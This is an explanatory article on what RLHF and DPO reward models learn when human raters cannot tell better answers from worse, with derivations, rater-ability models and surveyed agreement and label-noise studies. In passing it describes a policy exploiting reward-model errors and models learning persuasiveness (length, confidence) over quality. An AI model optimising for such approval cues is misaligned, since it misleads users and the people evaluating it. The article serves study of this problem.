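# What preference training learns from comparisons where human raters perform at chance

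## How comparisons train a model and what "at chance" means

Preference training adjusts a language model to human judgements of its answers. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers gather many of these choices and train the model to produce more responses like the ones raters picked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training is appealing because raters only have to choose between responses. As Zhao points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an open-ended question may have many acceptable answers, and people can often say which of two is better without being able to write the ideal one.

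All of this assumes that the rater can tell which response is better. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that finds the free hours in a shared calendar. Both responses are three hundred lines long, have tidy comments, and give the right output on the example in the prompt, but one drops a booking whenever two bookings end at the same minute. The rater has fifteen minutes, does not find the flaw, and has to choose anyway. The choice enters the dataset as a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which one the rater preferred. It has the same form and weight as a comparison in which one program failed to run.

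Suppose raters pick the sound program about half the time over many pairs like this one. The model might learn nothing from their labels, because the right and wrong choices cancel. The labels might instead add noise, pushing the model in arbitrary directions that other data has to outweigh. Or raters who cannot find the flaw might choose by something they can see, such as the more confident explanation at the top of the file. The model then learns persuasiveness, meaning whatever makes a response win approval without making it better. The outcome depends on how training uses each label and on what raters do when they cannot tell which program is sound.

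### From a label to a trained model

Developers usually start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions from written examples. They sample responses from it and ask raters to compare them. Raters may also rank several responses together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes rankings of four to nine responses, and each ranking yields many pairs.

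The developers then train a reward model. This is typically a language model with a single number as its output, the score r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x. Last comes the policy, the language model that people will actually use. The developers train it to raise its score while staying near the model they started from, so that it maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

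Here π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhao warns that without this penalty, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose:

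P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference between the two scores is the margin. The logistic function σ turns the margin into a probability: a margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. To fit the scores, developers look for the ones that make the labels they collected as likely as possible. For a single comparison the loss, which training tries to make small, is

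loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

with y_w for the response that the rater preferred and y_l for the one that lost. If the reward model already puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the two level, the loss is 0.69, and if it puts the preferred response 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. The full loss is the average over all comparisons.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. The penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the score of a response equals β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the margin, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

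The loss depends only on the margin, the difference between the two scores. Adding the same amount to the scores of both calendar programs doesn't change the loss, so a score doesn't measure absolute quality, and a high score may mean only that the alternatives were worse.

The data are also sparse. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast reward modelling with public chatbot leaderboards, where raters' votes decide matches between whole models. On the leaderboard they describe, 130 models had played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore receives a single verdict on the two calendar programs, with no indication that raters split evenly on them. An even split can show up only across many different pairs that have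 features in common.

According to Sun and colleagues, the score measures quality if every response has a fixed true value, each rater perceives that value with some personal bias and picks whichever response seems better, and the differences in bias across raters follow a logistic curve centred on zero. Errors then scatter evenly around the truth, and with enough comparisons the fitted scores approach the true values up to a constant. Zhao more cautiously interprets the score as representing whatever aspects of a response the raters were using, which seems the safer interpretation for hard comparisons.

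Agreement with raters does not show that a reward model can tell a sound response from a flawed one if the raters can't. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) sets the standard that scores should predict the probability that humans prefer one response to another. A reward model could fully meet that standard and still give the flawed calendar program the same score as the sound one, because raters choose each equally often.

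### Rater ability and the quality gap

To separate what raters prefer from what is better, one needs a model of the rater. Sun and colleagues use a simple one:

P(label is correct) = σ( a × Δ )

Here a is the rater's ability, which is at least zero, and Δ is the quality gap, the difference in true value between the two responses. With a gap of 2, a rater of ability 1 labels correctly 88% of the time, a rater of ability 0.5 does so 73% of the time, and a rater of ability 0.1 only 55%.

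The formula gives 50% when either the gap or the raters' ability is zero. If both programs are equally good, an even split is the right result. If one program loses bookings and no rater can find out, the labels still split evenly and miss a real difference. Nobody can tell from the labels which case applies, but training loses supervision it could have used only in the second.

A reward model that exactly reproduces the raters' choices will assign a margin of a × Δ, where a is the raters' ability and Δ is the true gap between the responses. If ability were the same on every comparison, this would only stretch or shrink the scale. The responses would stay in the same order, which Sun and colleagues argue is all a reward model needs to get right. But a rater who spots a crash at once may have no ability to detect a flaw that appears only in a rare timing case. The score then counts visible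 faults at roughly their true size and hidden ones as zero, however serious they are.

An older model of image labelling, from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues' *Whose Vote Should Count More*, treats difficulty as a separate property of the item. It multiplies a labeller's ability by the item's easiness, so accuracy falls towards 50% as the item gets harder, even for good labellers. This fits the calendar programs better than a formula in which difficulty comes only from a small gap, because the gap between those programs is large and they are still hard to compare. The model also allows negative ability, which describes a labeller who can distinguish the categories but reliably gives the wrong one, out of malice or a consistent misunderstanding. Sun and colleagues' model rules this out because its accuracy never drops below 50%. It assumes that raters may guess at random but are never misled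 into reliably choosing the wrong answer, which is a strong assumption about the hardest comparisons.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as one who judges a comparison properly with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses the same model. A rater with η = 0.8 gets one label in ten wrong even when the answer is obvious. Carelessness spreads random labels across the whole dataset, while lack of ability concentrates them on the hard items. Better pay or closer supervision may fix carelessness but will do little for raters who are already trying. The two problems are hard to tell apart in practice because, as Liu and colleagues observe, careful and careless raters produce statistically similar labels on close calls.

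The difference between raters who are near chance and raters who are at chance also matters. If each of 101 raters is right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 50% of the time, adding raters doesn't make the majority vote more accurate.

### Agreement, accuracy and three ways to split evenly

Accuracy is how often a rater's label matches the gold label. The gold label is the best available answer to which response is better, and it can come from experts, long checking or automatic tests. Agreement is how often two raters give the same label. Raters are at chance when their accuracy on choices between two responses is about 50%, regardless of how often they agree. The term describes a set of comparisons, since a single label is either right or wrong.

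People often use agreement between raters as a stand-in for accuracy because it needs no gold label. This works if the raters err independently, since higher agreement then indicates labels further from chance. For example, two such raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while two who guess at random agree on 50%.

Now drop the independence. Suppose there are 100 pairs of programs, each with one sound and one flawed program, and the sound one is longer in 50 pairs and shorter in the other 50. Every rater, unable to find the flaw, picks the longer program. Agreement is 100% and accuracy is 50%. On half of the pairs these raters behave like experts and on the other half like Whitehill and colleagues' labellers of negative ability, and the average comes out exactly where coin tosses would have put it. (How much raters agree on real preference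 data is a matter of measurement.)

Three cases can therefore hide behind labels that seem to carry no verdict on quality.

When a rater has no basis for choosing and guesses, the label is a coin flip that no feature of the responses predicts. Opposite labels on similar pairs push the scores in opposite directions, and these effects cancel on average.

A shared error is a mistake that many raters make for the same reason. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two likely reasons: a longer response can look more helpful, and a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. These errors follow a pattern, so they don't cancel out across labels, and the reward model learns them.

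Raters can disagree because their tastes differ, without any of them being mistaken. Given two correct explanations of the calendar program, one short and one thorough, half the raters may prefer the short one and half the thorough one. Bista therefore distinguishes ambiguous preferences from label noise. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that preference data typically have no true label, because raters may legitimately differ. That is plausible for tone or length, but not for whether a program loses bookings. When responses differ only in matters of taste, there is no gold label to measure accuracy against, so it would be wrong to describe the raters as at chance.

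| Case | Two raters, same pair | One rater, asked twice | Accuracy | What predicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | agree about half the time | same answer about half the time | about 50% | nothing |
| Shared error | nearly always agree | nearly always the same answer | 50% if the misleading cue is unrelated to quality, lower if it favours the worse response | the cue, such as length |
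| Difference of taste | agree about half the time if tastes divide evenly | nearly always the same answer | undefined | who the rater is |

Liu and colleagues propose monitoring raters' effort by asking them the same question twice. This separates guessing from taste, but it does not expose a shared error, because a rater who mistakes length for quality will do so both times. Detecting a shared error requires a gold label, or at least a test of whether some irrelevant feature predicts the choices. Ordinary preference data usually include neither repeated questions nor gold labels. They are also a poor record of taste. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ in their preferences, pairwise labels cannot identify the mixture of preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

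A single label can also mix these cases. A rater who cannot find the flaw in either calendar program may pick the one with shorter functions because they sincerely and reasonably prefer short functions. The label accurately reflects the rater's taste, but it is no better than a coin toss for judging which program works. The dataset stores only one preference, so the reward model cannot separate taste from correctness.

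## How often raters agree and how often they are right

A dataset with one label per comparison doesn't show which labels were guesses. To find out, researchers have to collect labels from several raters on the same pair, a second label from the same rater later on, or gold labels, none of which training requires.

Labels from several raters show which pairs are in dispute, but a handful of raters can't establish whether raters are guessing on any single pair. Five raters who guess will split three to two on 62.5% of pairs. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, still split three to two on 44% of them. It would take something like 800 raters to distinguish a pair on which raters are right 55% of the time from one on which they guess. Researchers therefore measure chance performance over a set of comparisons, and the result depends heavily on which comparisons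 they include.

Some methods try to estimate how accurate raters are by using answers from several raters, without any gold labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has one true preference that nobody observes. They model each rater with a table that gives the probability of each answer under each possible true preference. Their procedure alternates between estimating the true preferences, with more weight on raters whose tables indicate higher accuracy, and re-estimating each rater's table from how often the rater matched those estimates.

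This works if raters err independently. But suppose two raters always pick the longer of two programs, a third always finds the flaw, and length is unrelated to soundness. The first two always agree, and the third agrees with them half the time, so the procedure will score the first two as perfect and the third as a guesser. The model also uses the same table for a rater on every comparison and has no difficulty term like Whitehill and colleagues', so it can't represent a rater who is reliable on easy pairs and at chance on hard ones.

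### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement makes no allowance for how often two raters would give the same label by luck. Cohen's kappa does:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

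Suppose two raters each mark 90% of responses as safe and the rest as unsafe, and they agree on 85% of them. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. When raters instead compare two responses shown in random order, each rater picks the first about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%.

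Low agreement was already a problem in early work on training language models from human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had raters pick the best of four text samples. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with their hired raters 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper later reported about 73% agreement among its raters, and Anthropic's 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant reported about 63% between its researchers and its crowdworkers.

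Two papers from 2023 report similar rates of agreement. For *UltraFeedback*, three raters judged 400 comparisons, with ties allowed. The language model GPT-4 matched individual raters 59.7% of the time, and the raters matched each other about as often. *Peering Through Preferences* reports that a fourth rater agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time.

These percentages cannot be compared without correcting for the number of options. The correction below assumes that raters who were guessing would choose each option equally often.

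| Who is compared | Options | Raw agreement | Agreement by luck | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, among themselves | 4 | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| The same authors and hired raters, sentiment | 4 | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| The same authors and hired raters, summaries | 4 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 and raters in *UltraFeedback* | 3 | 59.7% | 33% | 0.40 |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, 2022 | 2 | about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

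Even after correction, the same agreement rate can result from very different shares of comparisons at chance. If every pair has a right answer and errors are independent, the 63% in the last row could come from two raters who are each right about 75% of the time on every pair, with no pair at chance. It could also come from two raters who are certain and correct on 26% of pairs and guess on the other 74%. Real data probably lie somewhere between these extremes, but the agreement rate isn't enough to determine where.

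The rate at which raters agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. When two raters disagree about a pair that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Two raters who disagree on 37% of such pairs therefore have an average accuracy of at most 81.5%, and it could be far lower if they also make the same errors.

### The same rater, asked again

Comparing one person's answers to repeated questions rules out differences between people as a cause of inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for closely similar items that the same person had scored. PRISM contains scores for model responses from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. Both use scales of about 100 points. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

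Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, so the overall rate could be 20% only if some raters with many pairs were very consistent. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates instability, because four of the seven prompt pairs behind it actually differed in harmfulness.

The other three pairs give a cleaner result because the requests in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. Across 281 cases, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

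Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion, as when one person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to judgements formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. Because all 44 cases were selected for their differing scores, they illustrate kinds of instability but don't measure how common it is.

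Scores can also drift without changing a choice. A rater who scores more generously in the afternoon may still prefer the same response in a pair, so these rates don't directly measure how often preference labels are coin flips. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to be consistent when one response is clearly better.

In PluriHarms, less consistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If this pattern holds up, averaging over more raters won't remove its effect. Some of the correlation may come from the scale, though, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary.

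### Estimates of wrong labels in public datasets

Estimates of how many public preference labels are wrong range from almost none to almost half. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give these shares for five datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | humans and a language model | 1.4% |
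| HelpSteer | humans | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | humans | 39.0% |
| SHP, built from votes on Reddit | humans | 47.8% |

No one checked these labels against the truth. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on other examples and flags the label if the classifier is confident enough in a different one. Cleanlab can therefore flag correct labels that are hard to predict and miss errors that raters make predictably. For example, if raters always preferred the longer response, the classifier would learn to do the same, and Cleanlab would flag nothing.

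The two highest estimates may also count some correct labels as errors. Pan and colleagues' method treats each response separately, as good or bad. Their count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is twice the number of comparisons in its training set, which suggests that they split each pair. But the winner of a comparison may be a poor response that beat a worse one. A classifier given only the winner could reasonably rate it bad, and Cleanlab would then flag a label that was correct as a comparison.

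*RLTHF* (2025) arrived at 25% for the same Anthropic data by counting the comparisons on which a reward model scored the response the human had rejected higher than the one the human chose. For TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the share was 20%. After flipping these labels, the researchers trained new policies with DPO and measured how often they beat the starting model. The win rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on the Anthropic data and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. These gains are some evidence that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled, at least on the Anthropic data. Still, the estimate depends heavily on the method, since two methods gave 25% and 39% for the same dataset.

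Comparisons have a real gold label when a program can score the outcome. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences between recordings of a simulated robot hand handling a pen with the reward that the simulator computes. The human labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another, so their accuracy was 40% and 45%, worse than guessing. Raters who fall clearly below 50% on a large set are following either a misleading cue or a standard of good movement that the programmed reward doesn't capture. The contradiction rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

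### Experts predicting which research idea will work

Research ideas are a better test because experiments show which one works and experts care about the answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to predict which of two ideas would do better when tested. For example, they might be given two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety training and have to predict which succeeds more often.

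Wen and colleagues took the gold labels from experiments in published papers. In each pair, they labeled the idea that won on more benchmarks as better, and they dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. They left results out of the idea descriptions. Trained students then checked the 1,585 test items against the original papers, and over four rounds the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

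For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 of the pairs. About two thirds had published on their assigned topic, and they had written 18.6 papers on average. They spent nine minutes on a typical pair and wrote down their reasons.

The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true figure could be above 60%. Wen and colleagues also took the best-scoring expert in each topic, which gave 60.0%, and called this a ceiling for human performance. That score is poor evidence of skill, because they chose the experts by their results on these same pairs. If five people each guessed by coin toss on nine pairs, the highest score would average about 69%.

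An expert's answer matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues note is close to the agreement between reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference. Some of this agreement is automatic because each vote counts towards its own majority. Five people flipping coins would each match their majority 68.75% of the time. If the experts agreed because they were accurate, and their errors were independent, each should have been right about 71% of the time and the majority about 85% of the time. The majority was right only 49% of the time, so whatever view the experts shared had little to do with which idea worked.

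That view seems to have included a preference for mathematics. Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had done worse, and the experts often chose the complex idea anyway. They shared this error even though they knew the subject and had ample time.

Wen and colleagues also built a system to make the same predictions. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier idea pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers. It scored 64.4% on the experts' 45 pairs, with seven more correct answers than the experts' majority vote, but this gap could be partly due to chance. Its score of 77% on the full test set is much more reliable. The scoring was also stricter for the model, which was shown each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the right idea both times.

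Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% even with the paper search. General knowledge of the field was not enough, and the improvement came from training on the results of earlier experiments.

To check whether the system had learned a shortcut, Wen and colleagues had a language model propose features that could reveal the answer, and kept 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% where a feature pointed to the right idea and 68.5% where it pointed to the wrong one. For one feature, mathematical complexity, the figures were 79.7% and 73.8%. So the system relies on such features to some degree, but its accuracy stays well above chance when they point to the wrong idea. It was also about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had.

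They then tested the system on unpublished ideas, and it was right on 63.6% of 33 pairs. To get the gold labels for those pairs, researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. A preference dataset built from nine-minute judgements doesn't include that work.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the exercise with much smaller models and 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. After training on outcomes, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% on the paper's test set, while GPT-5, a far larger model without this training, scored 61.1%. Another version of the small model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set. A pair again counts as correct only if the model gives the right answer in both orders, so independent guessing would score 25%. The skill is fairly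 narrow. On pairs from outside NLP, the small models scored at most a few points higher than GPT-5, and no model reached 50%.

Mule and colleagues also sorted pairs by the gap between the two ideas' scores. The trained model was right on 71% of the closest pairs and about 85% of the rest. GPT-5 showed no such improvement, scoring 62% on the closest pairs and 56% on the widest, although the widest group has only 91 pairs. A large gap in quality evidently doesn't make a comparison easy for every judge, which supports Whitehill and colleagues' choice to treat difficulty as separate from the gap. No humans took part in this study, and Wen and colleagues don't break down their experts' accuracy by difficulty, so it is unclear whether the experts were at chance on all 45 pairs or did well on some and badly on others.

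In these studies, experts had little or no ability to pick the better idea. A model trained on labels from experiments was right on three out of four pairs in the same kind of comparison, so the descriptions contained enough information to pick the better idea most of the time. Training on the experts' labels would have taught a model little except perhaps their taste for mathematics.

### Inability or taste

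Most visible disagreement about everyday conversations seems to come from differences in raters' standards and preferences. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) reread part of Anthropic's HH data and sorted the comparisons with low agreement by cause. In 37% of them, raters applied the same criterion with different strictness. In 29% they cared about different things, such as a direct answer or a helpful follow-up question, and in 28% the prompt was a matter of personal taste. Only 2% were mistakes, in which the rejected response was clearly better.

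Of the cases where the new raters judged both responses to be bad, Yeh and colleagues attributed 39% to harmful suggestions in both responses and 36% to false or irrelevant content in both. The original raters could not mark both responses as bad and had to pick one. Many of their labels in these cases may be close to random, but this does little harm if neither response was worth learning from.

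The 2% is best taken as a minimum for inability, because a sample of disputed comparisons leaves out the ones on which every rater made the same mistake. Such mistakes do occur. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that assertive wording changes how many factual errors people think they see. The people who reread the data could also count only the mistakes they noticed. They could easily spot a mistaken date suggestion in a short chat, but they too would probably have missed a bug that loses a booking in three hundred lines of code.

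Experts can disagree for considered reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the responses rather than between the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention disorders.

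In interviews, each psychiatrist described a consistent approach. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the reply would keep the person seeking help, and the third put cultural context first. Reliability was lowest for how well a response stated the limits of an AI system. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 on this scale because hardly any reminded users that they were talking to an AI. The first thought it was enough for a response to recommend professional help and not pose as therapy. All three had attended a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, so they are less likely to have disagreed simply because they misunderstood them.

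Some of this disagreement would disappear in preference data. If one psychiatrist scores everything a point lower than another, both will still choose the same response from a pair. But the third psychiatrist's scores were nearly constant, so most pairs would tie on that scale, and the psychiatrist would have to choose based on something else.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects clinical philosophy and not error. The interviews are better evidence for the role of philosophy than for the absence of error. Nobody followed what happened to people who received such replies, so there is no gold label, and raters with a coherent philosophy can still predict outcomes poorly. The NLP experts also had reasons for their judgments. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. Although how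 frank an AI system should be about its limits is a question of values, three principled psychiatrists could all be at chance on the factual question of whether a particular reply makes self-harm more likely.

Counts of acceptable answers have a similar weakness as evidence. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each of three responses to prompts about local issues, with three people per prompt. At least two responses won majority approval on 79% of the 107 prompts, which Chua and colleagues take as a sign that several answers can be valid at once. Some questions surely do have several valid answers. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when the wider federation formed. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce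 two or more majority-approved answers on about 80% of prompts. The case for real differences in outlook therefore rests on the reasons participants wrote down rather than on the 79%.

A more direct test would be to give raters the missing information and ask again. Two raters who disagree about the calendar programs could see the input that makes one program lose a booking. If both then choose the sound program, the earlier disagreement came from failing to see the flaw. If one still prefers the other program for its shorter functions, taste explains at least part of the disagreement. The test requires someone who can find the flaw, and on the hardest comparisons nobody on the rating team may be able to.

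## What a reward model learns from coin-flip labels

Suppose none of the raters can find the lost booking, and they choose between the two calendar programs at random. The Bradley-Terry loss is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how their labels affect the scores.

### The best margin for a split vote

Take one pair of responses, A and B, and imagine that a very large number of raters label it. A share p of them prefers A. Write m for the margin, r(A) − r(B). Each label for A adds a loss of −log σ(m), and each label for B adds −log σ(−m), so the expected loss per label is

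L(m) = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The derivative of the first logarithmic term, −log σ(m), is −(1 − σ(m)). The derivative of the second, −log σ(−m), is σ(m). Weighting them by the two shares gives

dL/dm = −p (1 − σ(m)) + (1 − p) σ(m) = σ(m) − p

So the gradient is the preference rate that the reward model predicts minus the rate among raters. Training lowers the margin when the prediction is too high and raises it when the prediction is too low. It comes to rest where σ(m) = p, which means

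m* = log( p / (1 − p) )

The second derivative of the loss, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), is always positive, so the loss has only one minimum. The best margin is 2.20 if 90% of raters prefer A, 1.10 if 75% do, 0.20 if 55% do, and exactly zero if 50% do.

Training on coin-flip labels is therefore different from leaving the pair out. Suppose the reward model has learned from other comparisons that lost bookings are bad, and scores the sound calendar program 2 points higher. It then predicts that 88% of raters will prefer that program. If raters actually split evenly, the gradient is 0.38, and training pulls the two scores together. Without the pair, the margin would have stayed the same. Given enough labels, the reward model wrongly learns that the programs are equally good.

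Coin-flip labels can also shrink the reward margin on pairs that raters judge well. Suppose raters can spot a booking bug in half of the pairs that contain one. They are right on 90% of those pairs and guess on the other half. If the reward model can't distinguish the two groups, it fits the overall preference rate of 70% and learns a margin of 0.85 for every pair. If it can, it learns a margin of 2.20 where raters could see the bug and zero where they couldn't.

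### When each pair has one label

In most preference datasets each pair has only one label, so the observed share p is either 1 or 0. When p = 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − 1, which is negative at every finite margin, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three responses. The first has a true score of 1 and the other two 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single label has a 27% chance of favouring the worse response. Whichever response it favours, a reward model that fits the data completely will push the margin between the first and third responses towards infinity. In the 27% of cases where the label is wrong, a policy that simply maximises the score ends up with the worse response. If the label were a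 coin flip, this would happen 50% of the time.

A real reward model has less freedom than this because one network computes all the scores, so the margins of similar pairs move together. When a margin is zero, each label pushes it up or down by 0.5, whether the rater knew the answer or guessed. Over 1,000 similar pairs, labels at 90% accuracy add up to a net push of 400 in the right direction. Coin-flip labels mostly cancel, leaving a net push of around 16 in a random direction, which is noise that other data have to outweigh.

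Coin-flip labels cancel out only if the reward model treats the pairs as similar. If it trains on the same data enough times to distinguish individual pairs, it can fit each coin flip separately. Zhu and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper's observation that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can rise after a single pass through the data, and Pan and colleagues likewise warn that reward models tend to memorise noisy labels. For a fixed set of responses, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the number of labels grows without limit, but preference datasets have far too few labels per response for this to apply.

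### How much a label is worth

Labels slightly better than chance carry only a little information. If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label at accuracy a is 2a − 1, which is the signal. A single label has a standard deviation of at most 1, and the standard deviation of an average over n independent labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the signal halves, detecting it equally well takes four times as many labels, so the information per label scales as (2a − 1)².

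| Accuracy | Signal, 2a − 1 | Information, (2a − 1)² | Labels equal to one perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 | about 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

A label that is correct 55% of the time carries 1/64 of the information of one that is correct 90% of the time, and a label at 50% carries none. If anything, the 1/64 figure overstates the value of the weaker label, because it ignores that accurate labels also vary less. On a single pair, a majority vote of 65 raters at 55% is right only 79% of the time, and it takes about 160 of them to match one rater at 90%.

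*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) defines the quality of a crowd of paid online workers as the average of (2a − 1)², where a is each worker's accuracy. It proves that the number of labels each task needs is inversely proportional to this quality. Crowds with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in quality. If every worker is right 55% of the time, the quality is 0.01. If one worker in ten is always right and the other nine guess, average accuracy is still 55% but the quality is 0.1, so each task needs only a tenth as many labels. This reduction requires an algorithm that identifies the good workers from the pattern of agreement, like Huang and colleagues' procedure, and it assumes that all tasks are equally hard. The algorithm can't help on pairs where every rater guesses, because no rater is more accurate than the others.

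Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a similar result for preference training. They assume that each label has the same known probability ε of being reversed, and bound the error of the trained policy by a multiple of

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d / n)

with d parameters and n comparisons. Since accuracy is 1 − ε, the term 1 − 2ε is the same 2a − 1, and keeping the bound fixed requires n to grow as 1/(2a − 1)². This is an upper limit for a simplified kind of policy and a loss corrected for noise, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast for any particular model.

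Two raters who are each right with probability a, and who err independently, agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals ½ + ½(2a − 1)². Correcting this for lucky agreement on a choice between two options gives (2a − 1)². The corrected agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers was 0.26, so the average label would carry about a quarter of the information of a perfect one. Shared errors would make the true figure lower. If raters are certain on some pairs and guess on the rest, all of the information is about the pairs they find easy.

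### Reversing labels at random

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested how bad labels affect reward models by deliberately reversing some of the labels in four public datasets. The models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Their performance mostly held up until 30 to 40% of the labels were reversed. At 30%, they kept between 79% and 95% of the accuracy they had reached with the original labels.

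Their confidence held up less well, with predicted probabilities gathering around 50% as Shen and colleagues reversed more labels. The derivation above explains both results. Reversing a share ε of labels turns a preference rate p into ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), which stays on the same side of one half as long as ε is below 50%. With 30% reversed, a rate of 90% becomes 66%, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay the same even when the margin shrinks by more than two thirds.

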